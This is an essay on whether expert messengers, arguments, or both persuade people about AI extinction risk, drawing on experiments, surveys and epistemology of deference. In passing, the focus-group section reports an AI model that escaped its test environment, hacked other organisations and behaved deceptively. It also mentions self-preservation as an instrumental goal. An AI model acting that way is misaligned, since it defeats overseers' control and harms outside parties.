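Switching from good news to bad moved the average by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by two at most. The messenger significantly affected only one outcome, whether people preferred a fridge with AI. With so many outcomes, that could easily be chance.

An effect of the messenger is harder to rule out for support for regulation. Bad news from the scientist raised support for regulating AI companies by 7.6 points. The average for the two messengers was 5.4, so if the groups were equal in size, the journalist's version raised it by only about 3.3. That gap wasn't statistically significant, but the reported p-value implies that the experiment could reliably detect a gap on this question only if it was about nine points or more.

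The two labels also differed less than they seem to, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had scientific authority. To learn what that authority adds, researchers would need to include a messenger who lacks it.

The bad news also lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, even though the text was about energy. This happened with both messengers. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar spillover in the other direction, when headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harms.

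In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), each of 1,601 participants read an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Average support rose by 9.74 points.

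Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (95% confidence interval: 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. This implies that naming a human expert as the author added about 1.15 points, or 12% of the average effect. Assuming similar uncertainty around that estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about three points, which would be about a third of the average effect.

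Most people believed the label they saw (95% for the AI label and 89% for the human label), so disbelief doesn't explain why the differences were small. A better explanation is that the label added only one more expert to those already in the text. Gallegos and colleagues had the AI write the texts using evidence and expert endorsement, so even people who saw no label read that experts favoured the policy.

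### Why a label on an argument tests so little

Everyone in these labelling experiments has read the argument, so the label's effect is b1 + b3, not b1, in the formula for the four-group experiment. In the invented example, a labelling experiment would measure the cue's one-point effect on people who have read the argument, but not its three-point effect on people who haven't.

The name on a warning might matter more when the warning gives no argument. Someone who reads a detailed text about AI's energy use can judge whether it makes sense, and a scientist's name mainly suggests that the facts are right. But someone who reads only that Geoffrey Hinton fears human extinction has nothing else to judge, so replacing Hinton with an unknown person leaves hardly any evidence.

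The results suggest that a competent article explaining why AI might be dangerous would persuade readers about as well under an unfamiliar name as under a famous one. They don't show that people ignore experts. Even the narrower conclusion extrapolates from energy use and college sports to a much stranger claim, and readers may want more reassurance that the person making it isn't a crank.

### Party leaders and policy arguments

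Political scientists have run the full four-group experiment with party leaders in place of scientists. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested 48 messages on 24 policy issues for *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021, more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden each gave their opinions on five of the issues on a seven-point scale. Before answering, they saw their own leader's position, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither.

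Some Trump voters, for example, read that waterboarding and similar techniques had rarely produced reliable intelligence. Others read this and also learned that Trump supported such techniques. Rand and Tappin's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy) reports that the researchers expected the second group to be less receptive, but the arguments moved both groups by a similar amount. This held across issues and types of voter. The leaders' positions also moved people, often more than the arguments did. In the formula, b1 and b2 were both nonzero and b3 was close to zero.

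This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. The experiment collected about 25,000 answers, and its results held up when Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*.

It is less clear why the leaders had any influence. The university's summary, *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), says voters treat a leader's position as useful information and aren't blindly loyal. The experiment is evidence against a loyalty so strong that people stop listening to the other side. But a voter who always moves half a point towards the leader out of loyalty, and then weighs the arguments normally, would also produce a b3 of zero. The result shows that people can both follow a leader and respond to reasons, but it doesn't show why they follow.

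The relative size of the two effects varies between studies. Bullock's (2011) *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* reports two experiments in which information about a policy affected attitudes at least as much as the positions of party elites did. Bullock adds that people rarely have even a modest amount of such information. Cues may therefore dominate in everyday life because people rarely hear the reasons. Semafor's readers, for example, learned that Paul Christiano was afraid but not why.

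A newer study seems to contradict Tappin and colleagues. Interactions are symmetrical, so if arguments have the same effect with or without a party cue, the cue must also have the same effect with or without arguments. But according to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that clear policy information made people less likely to let party cues determine their opinions. Urging people to think harder had no measurable effect. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of information. A plain description of a policy gives voters information they would otherwise have to guess from their party's support for it, whereas an argument against the policy doesn't.

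Neither result carries over directly to AI. Tappin and colleagues paired a leader who was for a policy with a text against it, so the cue and the argument couldn't overlap. Expert warnings and the case for extinction risk can overlap because they support the same conclusion. So b3 could be negative for AI even if it is zero in politics.

A messenger's name seems to matter when it shows which side a message is on. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. When the messenger was from their own party rather than the other party, Republicans trusted the messenger more, by 1.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and their support for the technology was 0.37 points higher. Among Democrats, the differences were 1.26 and 0.41 points. The messenger's party affected trust in the messenger about three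 times as much as it affected support for the technology.

An endorsement from the wrong person can also do harm. In the COVID-19 experiments in *Endorsements vs. information*, endorsements by partisan figures often made people less willing to be vaccinated, and Trump's endorsement polarised them. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often made people more willing and rarely polarised them.

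### What people infer about the scientists

People usually judge a warning partly by how much they trust the experts, but a warning can also change that trust. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) found this in an experiment on climate change with 2,545 Americans. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, they rated their own belief in this, the scientists' skill at finding the truth, and the scientists' bias, meaning a tendency to take a position whatever the evidence.

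Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale, so an increase from 50% to 97% raised belief by about 11 points. The same increase led people to rate the scientists in the majority about seven points higher on skill and about five points higher on bias.

People can consistently see agreement among scientists as a sign of both greater skill and greater bias. Scientists might agree because they are good at finding the truth or because they all push the same line, and the more they agree, the more likely it is that at least one of these is true. A long list of signatories on an AI warning could produce the same mixed reaction.

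Orchinik and colleagues estimate that changes in the scientists' perceived credibility accounted for 45% of the effect of agreement on belief in their main sample, 40% in a second sample and 9% in a third. They summarise this as up to about 40%. Perceived skill mattered more than perceived bias in all three samples. The estimates vary too much to support any particular share. They also have the same weakness as the gateway studies, because the researchers measured people's views of the scientists rather than randomly assigning them.

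The other two groups in the experiment provide better evidence because the researchers assigned the information at random. One group read a paragraph about the long history of climate science. This raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 4.4, even though the paragraph included nothing about how likely such change was. The other group read about how scientific institutions limit bias, which had a less certain effect. So giving people a reason to respect experts can make the same expert cue more persuasive, though the gain is small. A test on AI might describe what Hinton and Yoshua Bengio contributed to neural networks before reporting that they signed the extinction statement.

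Responses also varied a good deal around the averages. When the agreement rose from 97% to 99%, belief fell for 54% of participants. Some of this must be noise, because people rarely repeat an answer exactly on a 100-point scale. But some people may find near-unanimity suspicious.

### When experts disagree

Disagreement among experts can weaken a warning because fewer of them support the claim and because those who do look less skilled. In the experiment by Orchinik and colleagues, belief in human-caused climate change was about 11 points lower when experts were evenly split than when 97% agreed.

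AI researchers are divided, but how divided they seem depends on what journalists report. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of the 111 AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. Read separately, the two reports give very different impressions, though a researcher could hold both views, since one can worry about a catastrophe without expecting it soon.

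Disagreement about a risk also differs from disagreement about a fact, because a risk can be worth worrying about even when experts disagree about how large it is. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge thought it might collapse, most people wouldn't drive across it. Suppose half of AI experts put the chance of extinction at 20% and the other half at 0.1%. Someone who trusted both groups equally and averaged their estimates would get about 10%, which is high enough to worry about.

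The effect of hearing about disagreement should therefore depend on what a person believed before. It could alarm someone who thought only cranks feared extinction and reassure someone who thought every expert did. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI risk. An experiment would need to ask people beforehand how many experts they think are worried, because the two reactions could cancel out in the average.

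The reasons for the disagreement could matter too. The survey of 111 experts found one camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves. Learning this might lead some readers to discount the sceptics for not knowing a central argument, and others to question how important the argument is if most of the field has never heard of it.

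### Whom Americans trust on AI

Americans do distinguish AI scientists from other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples to rate each group on 13 qualities from 1 to 5, where higher is better. These are four of the average ratings, from February 2025 for AI scientists and scientists in general and from November 2023 for climate scientists:

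| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans rate AI scientists lower than scientists in general, and the gap is more than twice as large for trustworthiness as for competence. They apparently doubt AI scientists' judgement and intentions more than their ability. This distrust may weaken a warning less than expected, because in the climate research, perceived skill accounted for more of the effect than perceived bias.

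The lowest rating could even make a warning more believable. A person who thinks AI scientists create problems they didn't intend has little reason to believe their promises, but may well believe them when they admit that things could go wrong. A general measure of trust can't distinguish between these reactions. Researchers would have to ask separately whether people believe AI scientists' warnings and whether they believe their reassurances.

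Where the scientists work seems to matter as well. In a May 2026 poll of 1,501 adults, reported in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% didn't trust them at all. The question was about making decisions, though, and someone who doesn't want an executive to set the rules might still take that executive's warning seriously. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined.

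Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, asked whom people trust for guidance on AI safety. Respondents trusted university researchers and international bodies most, followed by researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody.

Among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% trusted nobody. If concern came mainly from trusting experts, we would expect these people to be more trusting than average, not less. Distrust of everyone involved with AI may itself be a reason to worry about it. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether the distrust or the concern came first, and 70% of the very concerned did trust somebody.

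Political differences in trust are smaller for AI scientists than for other scientists. On Walter and colleagues' five-point scale, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. A survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), taken in October 2025, also found that AI was not a polarised issue, though it did find partisan differences in whether people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Both surveys predate the warnings of September 2026.

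### Executives' warnings and a real incident

The most direct recent evidence on named messengers comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these groups, held in July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious wanted a message that would build support for AI safety rules.

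The July script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a real incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and behaved deceptively. Engagious calls the persuasive effect of this sizable, and the new script worked with both liberals and conservatives. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

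Conservatives and liberals rate AI scientists similarly, so conservatives were probably reacting more to the three executives in the July script than to AI experts in general. Engagious could have tested this by adding a university researcher who doesn't run a company.

The comparison between the rounds is suggestive at best. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or how far the dials moved. The rounds took place weeks apart, and the script changed in other ways. The August version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanizing. Engagious therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the incident.

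The argument for extinction risk explains why capable systems might work against people. The incident supports part of that argument by showing that one system already did something of the kind, but it doesn't explain why such behaviour should get worse or lead to extinction. Listeners also have to trust whoever reported it. If a frightening example persuades people more than three famous names do, that doesn't show they would follow the reasoning. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to see the names, the incident or the argument, all in the same week.

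The focus groups give another reason not to use policy support to measure concern about extinction. Even in July, participants supported the six safety policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

### Are executives' warnings marketing?

One reason to discount a warning from an AI executive is that it might be good for business. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains that if AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, investors may conclude that only a few companies can build it safely. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, has called such talk "part fundraising" and partly a way of "justifying their existence". Anthropic, whose chief executive has long argued that careful companies should build the most powerful AI before careless ones do, raised $30 billion in February 2026.

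The opposite view is that executives who frighten the public are speaking against their own interest. Voters who fear AI may demand regulation, and customers who fear it may avoid the product. Several chief executives told Axios privately that they were nervous about a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives argue that their warnings reflect genuine concern.

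AI companies have a weaker commercial motive to warn of extinction than to warn of lost jobs, though both sides tend to treat all warnings as alike. Many of the examples in the Axios article are about lost jobs and social disruption, and a company that sells automation has an obvious reason to say its product can do people's work. It is much harder to sell a product by saying that its successors might kill people, although an executive could still gain from that warning by presenting the company as the safe choice.

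Campaigners face the same accusation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump accuse AI safety advocates of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Anthropic received early investment from some of the movement's biggest donors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he also thinks many of them are too close to those companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt them.

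Suspicion of this kind, fair or not, can weaken a cue. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which a party's endorsement influenced its supporters significantly less when they also learned that lobbyists and campaign donors were behind it. If executives' warnings work similarly, a reader who has just heard about Anthropic's fundraising should be less moved by them.

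There is also some evidence that people pay more attention when a speaker says something unexpected. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, played people Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's speeches for and against immigration, or the same words read by an actor. The presidents added to the effect of the words only when they gave an unexpected message to members of their own party.

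In 2023, at least, an executive who warned about the company's own product was also saying something unexpected. By analogy, such a warning should work best on people who already look to that executive for guidance. In the Washington AI Network poll, Americans who used AI several times a day trusted an AI company's chief executive over their member of Congress on AI regulation, by 44% to 34%, while the general public preferred Congress. Executives' warnings may therefore have the most influence on these frequent users, who are only 18% of the population and probably already among the least worried.

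Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same one-sentence warning without reasons. They would tell one group that it came from the head of an AI company, another that it came from a university researcher, and a third that it came from an engineer who had resigned over safety. Half of each group would also read that warnings help AI companies raise money. If that information weakened the executive's warning much more than the other two, suspicion of the speaker's motives would explain part of the difference in the warnings' effects.

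## Should someone who has read the argument still count the experts' agreement?

Hinton and Bengio signed a statement about extinction risk. Their signatures should usually still matter to a reader who has worked through the case for that risk, but less than before she read it, because much of what she learned from the signatures was that a good case probably existed. How much less they should matter depends on how well she can judge the argument and on what the experts know that it leaves out.

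### When an argument makes the experts redundant

*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) makes a clear case for ignoring the experts once a reader can follow their argument. In its example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist. Then both present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow the details, the geologist now has hardly any advantage. But if one speaker gives a strong argument and the other a weak one, learning that they have the same credentials doesn't make their claims equally believable.

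In symbols, the claim is:

P(H | A, E) = P(H | A)

Here H is the claim that AI poses a serious risk of human extinction, A is how good the case for H is, and E is the fact that experts believe H. P(H | A) is the probability of H for someone who knows A, and P(H | A, E) is the probability for someone who also knows E. If the two are equal, A *screens off* E, meaning that someone who knows how good the case is learns nothing more about H from the experts' belief.

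The equation follows from a simple model of how experts form beliefs. If H is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe H because they have seen those arguments. Yudkowsky compares this to a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery, but should raise that to 90% on learning that the sprinkler is on. If they already know the sprinkler is on, learning that it is night won't change their estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

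Mizrahi is even more sceptical, and objects that nearly every account of appeals to experts assumes that an expert's judgement is evidence at all. If there is separate evidence for the claim, one can use that directly instead of relying on the expert.

But the equation fails if the reader judges the argument imperfectly, or if the experts have evidence that the argument leaves out. Yudkowsky accepts that one or the other is nearly always true. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may require intuitions that come only with decades of experience.

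Both problems arise with AI. One step in the case for extinction risk is that training may give a system goals its developers didn't want. A reader can follow that step without knowing how often this happens or how hard it is to fix, while someone who trains such systems should have a better idea. Staff at AI companies also work with systems that outsiders can't examine, and a short article leaves out most of what convinced its author. The same goes for experts who reject the argument. If Yann LeCun's doubts rest on long experience of building neural networks, a reader who has seen only a summary of them still has reason to give weight to his opinion.

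### What an endorsement is worth

We can use a *likelihood ratio* to measure how much an imperfect reader should count the experts' agreement as evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A person who learns the evidence multiplies their previous odds for the claim by this ratio.

Suppose a reader starts out 10% confident that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, which is odds of 1:9 (all numbers here are invented). She thinks leading experts are three times as likely to endorse this claim if it is true as if it is false, so their endorsement alone moves her to 3:9, or 25%. If she instead reads the argument and finds it convincing, and she is twice as likely to be convinced if the claim is true as if it is false, she moves to 2:9, or about 18%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she can multiply her starting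 odds by both ratios to get 6:9, or 40%.

The experts' agreement and the reader's own judgment aren't independent if the experts were convinced by the argument she has just read. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a strong case for the claim if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Experts endorse a strong case 88% of the time and a weak one 8% of the time. The reader is less discerning, and is convinced by 70% of strong cases and 20% of weak ones. The experts then endorse the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.72 if it is true and 0.24 if it is false. That is a ratio of 3, and the same calculation for the reader gives 2, both as before. But the two together have a ratio of about 3.6 instead of 6, so she ends up at 29% rather than 40%.

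If she could tell for certain that the case was strong, the ratio would be 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and her probability would be 31%. The endorsement would then add nothing, as in Yudkowsky's equation. Because she can't be certain, the endorsement raises her probability from 18% to 29%.

The experts' agreement should move a reader even more if she finds the argument weak. Her own reading alone should lower her confidence in the claim from 10% to about 6%. If she also knows that the experts endorse the claim, her confidence should be 19%, because there is a fair chance they saw something she missed.

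Some philosophers would object that the calculation counts only the reader's verdict, "I found it convincing", and ignores the argument itself. It relies on the principle that once a person has judged some evidence, the judgement replaces the evidence. Brian Weatherson's *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* rejects this principle, partly because it threatens a regress. If a judgement replaces the evidence, then a judgement about how good that judgement is should replace it in turn, and so on. On Weatherson's view, someone who has correctly seen that an argument is strong has more to weigh against the experts' verdicts than one verdict of her own. The best reply is that a person who has misjudged an argument usually feels just as sure. A reader who can't tell whether she has judged correctly has to allow for error somehow, and treating her own verdict as fallible evidence is a reasonable way to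 do it.

### Trust in the source

The ratio of 3 for the experts' endorsement depends on how far the reader trusts them. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, split an endorsement into two possibilities:

P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the source reports the truth and a 40% chance that it answers at random, as if by coin toss. The source then affirms H with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if H is true, and with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 4, and no evidence that she gets only through this source can have a higher ratio, however impressive it sounds.

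Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine sources and content in this way. They gave 97 sixth-form students in Wales short dialogues in which, for example, someone says a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Both the source and the amount of evidence affected the ratings, and the two interacted positively, with particularly high ratings for strong evidence from a reliable source.

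That makes sense, because the listener has only the source's word that the fifty experiments took place. The source's credibility matters less for an argument about what a capable system would have reason to do, since readers can check the logic themselves. It matters much more for reports that an AI model broke into another organisation's computers. So whether experts make the case for AI risk more persuasive may depend on whether that case rests on reasoning or on reported facts.

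Whether the source was *Science* or an email, though, it was passing on the evidence. Hahn and colleagues had no group that saw a source without evidence, so this wasn't the four-group experiment either. The students also rated what somebody else should think. In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates reported their own belief in an energy drink before and after reading a message from a consumer watchdog or a circular email. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the effects of source and content multiply in both experiments.

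In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) built a fuller model that includes both the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people rated how convincing a claim was after an expert had backed it, and their ratings were broadly consistent with the model's predictions. This suggests that ordinary people treat an expert's word roughly as they should, as evidence whose strength depends on who gives it, though it doesn't show that they judge any particular expert correctly.

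A strange claim can also make people trust its source less. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed people either expected claims (drink plenty of fluids for a bad cough) or unexpected ones (take valium). People trusted a source less after an unexpected claim, and they were influenced less by a source they didn't trust.

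The coin-tossing model shows how large this effect could be for a warning about extinction. Suppose someone is 10% confident in the claim and 60% confident in the source. When the source affirms the claim, their confidence in the claim rises to 31%, but their confidence in the source falls to 23%. If reading the argument had already raised their confidence in the claim to 18%, their confidence in the source would fall only to 35%. Giving reasons before naming the experts may therefore protect the experts' reputation, which would matter the next time they warned about something.

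### Hundreds of signatures and one argument

The 2023 extinction statement has hundreds of signatories, and it is tempting to count each of them as more evidence. Whether that is right depends on how they reached their views. The table shows how confident a reader who starts at 10% should become, using the same invented numbers as before:

| Endorsements | Each has separate evidence | Each judges the same argument | All copy the first |
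|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 31% | 25% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 31% | 25% |

If the experts have separate evidence, each endorsement triples the odds, and ten leave almost no doubt. If they have all judged the same argument, ten endorsements count for hardly more than two, and hundreds would count for no more than ten, even though no expert copies another. The endorsements make the reader nearly certain that the argument is strong, but a strong argument can still have a false conclusion.

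The column for copying follows a proof in *Experts* (Goldman 2001). Suppose a guru has followers who believe whatever the guru believes. They will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so their agreement gives an outsider no evidence that the guru is right. Goldman shows that the same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to share the first expert's belief when it is true than when it is false.

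Goldman doesn't require experts to work in isolation. A scientist can hear a colleague's reasons, think of new objections, find answers to them and end up agreeing. That agreement is additional evidence because the scientist might have disagreed. Some signatories of the extinction statement probably reached their views this way, while others probably trusted colleagues who had. The specialists in pandemics and climate may know a lot about large-scale risks, but most must be relying on AI researchers for the part about AI.

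The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we treat experts as independent until we have a reason not to, which would let us count them. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences, and that even novices can know this. That seems right for AI safety, where many researchers have read the same few books and essays.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle could fail, for example, when people choose whom to follow. If a hundred capable scientists have each looked at Hinton's record and decided to trust his judgement about AI, their agreement is some evidence that he deserves that trust, even if none of them has studied extinction risk. But this is only evidence about Hinton's reliability, so it can't be worth more than his own judgement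 would be to someone who trusted it completely.

How the names were gathered also matters. AI is a large field, and an organiser looking for a few hundred people willing to sign could perhaps find them even if the danger were small. The likelihood ratio for the whole list depends on how much harder it would be to find them in that case. A survey such as the one by Grace and colleagues is better evidence about the field because it also counts people who aren't worried, though most of its respondents have heard the same arguments too.

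### Should a reader think for herself at all?

The discussion so far assumes that readers should weigh the argument along with the experts' views, but Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that they often shouldn't. Hardwig thinks it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because a layperson's judgement is worse than an expert's, and combining the two gives a worse result than relying on the expert alone.

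Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One of the five groups that analysed the data then spent about 60 person-years on a third of it. Many of the authors wouldn't know how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. If physicists have to take one another's word even for that, a layperson can hardly do without experts. She can still have a good reason for her belief, because she can have good reason to think somebody else has good reasons for it.

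Hardwig holds that patients shouldn't diagnose themselves, even after reading up on their illness. Someone who has read a few articles on AI risk is in much the same position. She may raise objections, but only the experts can properly judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her.

Hardwig allows two exceptions. A layperson may refuse to defer if the expert is biased or dishonest. And if the best experts disagree, she must either suspend belief or decide on a basis that Hardwig admits isn't rational. AI researchers disagree a great deal about extinction, but a person can suspend belief about a danger without ignoring it, as with the bridge that half the engineers thought might collapse.

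Hardwig's account also requires an expert to have done sustained inquiry of a kind that works. It's hard to say whether inquiry into human extinction works, because nobody has been able to check a forecast of it.

Goldman replies to Hardwig that a layperson's trust needn't be blind. She may not be able to assess the experts' reasons, but she can have her own reasons for thinking one expert is better than another. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their biases and their track records.

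If a reader can check an argument's premises and see that they support the conclusion, she is directly justified in believing it. If she can't, she may still notice that one expert has an answer to every objection while the other never answers any, and conclude that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, because a quick and polished debater can seem well informed. A reader who makes it is still relying on the experts, since she has used the argument to decide which of them to believe.

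An expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Most people can't check it today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day, and a forecaster who keeps getting eclipses right has earned some trust. Nobody can build a track record this way by predicting extinction. But people who fear extinction also make predictions about nearer events, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year and whether they will misbehave, and a reader can check how often those are right.

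### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a strict form of deference, in which an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons. The person still has those reasons but no longer weighs them, just as a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without considering how rushed he is. Lackey (2018) describes this view and argues against it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*.

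Zagzebski argues for this from track records, following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do. If I always follow it, I make as few mistakes as it does. If I only give its view extra weight, I will sometimes overrule it, and in those cases I will keep making mistakes at my old rate. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats learn to predict green every time, so they are right 75% of the time. Humans predict green on about 75% of trials, and if they choose those trials at random, they are right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

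Lackey has several objections to Zagzebski's view. A person raised among white supremacists could conscientiously judge that her community's leaders are the best guides to the truth, and Zagzebski's view would make it rational for her to believe them. If two authorities disagree, a person who isn't allowed to weigh their views has no way to choose between them. Someone who stops gathering evidence because she has an authority will be left with very little evidence if she loses faith in it. A person who worried about AI only because Hinton did would be in that position if Hinton changed his mind.

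Zagzebski's best reply is that authorities can lose their authority for you by saying something outrageous. If a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you are surer that this is wrong than that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor stops being an authority for you. Lackey answers that comparing the doctor's advice with what you already know is just weighing evidence. Many people at first find a warning of human extinction outrageous, so this exception would let them stop deferring in exactly the case where deference is supposed to help.

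Lackey also points out that Raz's argument doesn't require anyone to discard her own reasons. A person could keep them all and give the expert's view so much weight that she always follows it, and she would make no more mistakes than the rats. She could do better still by following the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong. The argument also depends on a range of past cases in which the authority did better than she did, and there are no such cases for extinction.

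Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their word with our other evidence. A good adviser also explains her reasons and answers questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results tells him that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a colleague's word. The diagnosis is true and she may even know it, but she can't answer his questions, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it. Signatories from outside AI may be in a similar position. Paul Christiano acts as an adviser in Lackey's sense in his long statement, whereas readers have to take a bare figure of "more than 10%" on authority.

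The strongest objection to Lackey is that she leaves the weighing to the reader, who may be bad at it. Lackey quotes Paulina Sliwa's point that someone who suspects her moral judgement is biased can't fix this by deliberating further, because the bias may affect the deliberation too. A reader may find fault with every argument for extinction risk because she badly wants to believe that her children will be safe, or with none because she has been frightened. In either case she might do better to take an expert's word for it. I still side with Lackey on AI, mainly because the experts disagree and a reader can't choose among them without weighing something.

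### Distrusting a clever argument

A reader can also have good reason to distrust an argument because it is persuasive. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander, who ran the Slate Star Codex experiment, defends people who refuse to act on arguments they can't refute. His examples include Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying, and the argument that we live in a simulation. He has never heard a coherent argument against either or met anyone who fully accepts them.

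A reader can sensibly find an argument convincing and still hardly change her mind. If clever people can make a convincing case for almost anything, false claims will convince her about as often as true ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little evidence that a claim is true. The case for extinction risk calls for this caution because it draws an enormous conclusion from a few plausible premises.

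But a person who never acts on a surprising argument will miss the ones that are right, and if the argument is about extinction, she may not get a second chance. Alexander's caution also seems to apply to experts, who tend to be clever people who enjoy arguments. He also suspects that only very smart people can take ideas seriously without disaster. If he is right, experts' endorsement works as a filter. A layperson who can't tell a sound argument from a merely clever one can reasonably wait until people who know the field are convinced before taking it seriously.

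### What each view predicts for the four groups

These views lead to different predictions for the experiment in which people see an expert cue, the argument, both or neither. The table shows how confident a reader would be that AI poses a serious risk if she started at 10% and found the argument convincing. In the last row, her own reading has a ratio of only 1.2 until she learns that experts back the argument, and 2 afterwards.

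| View | Neither | Cue | Argument | Both | Interaction (points) | Interaction (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument screens off experts | 10% | 25% | 31% | 31% | −15 | −1.1 |
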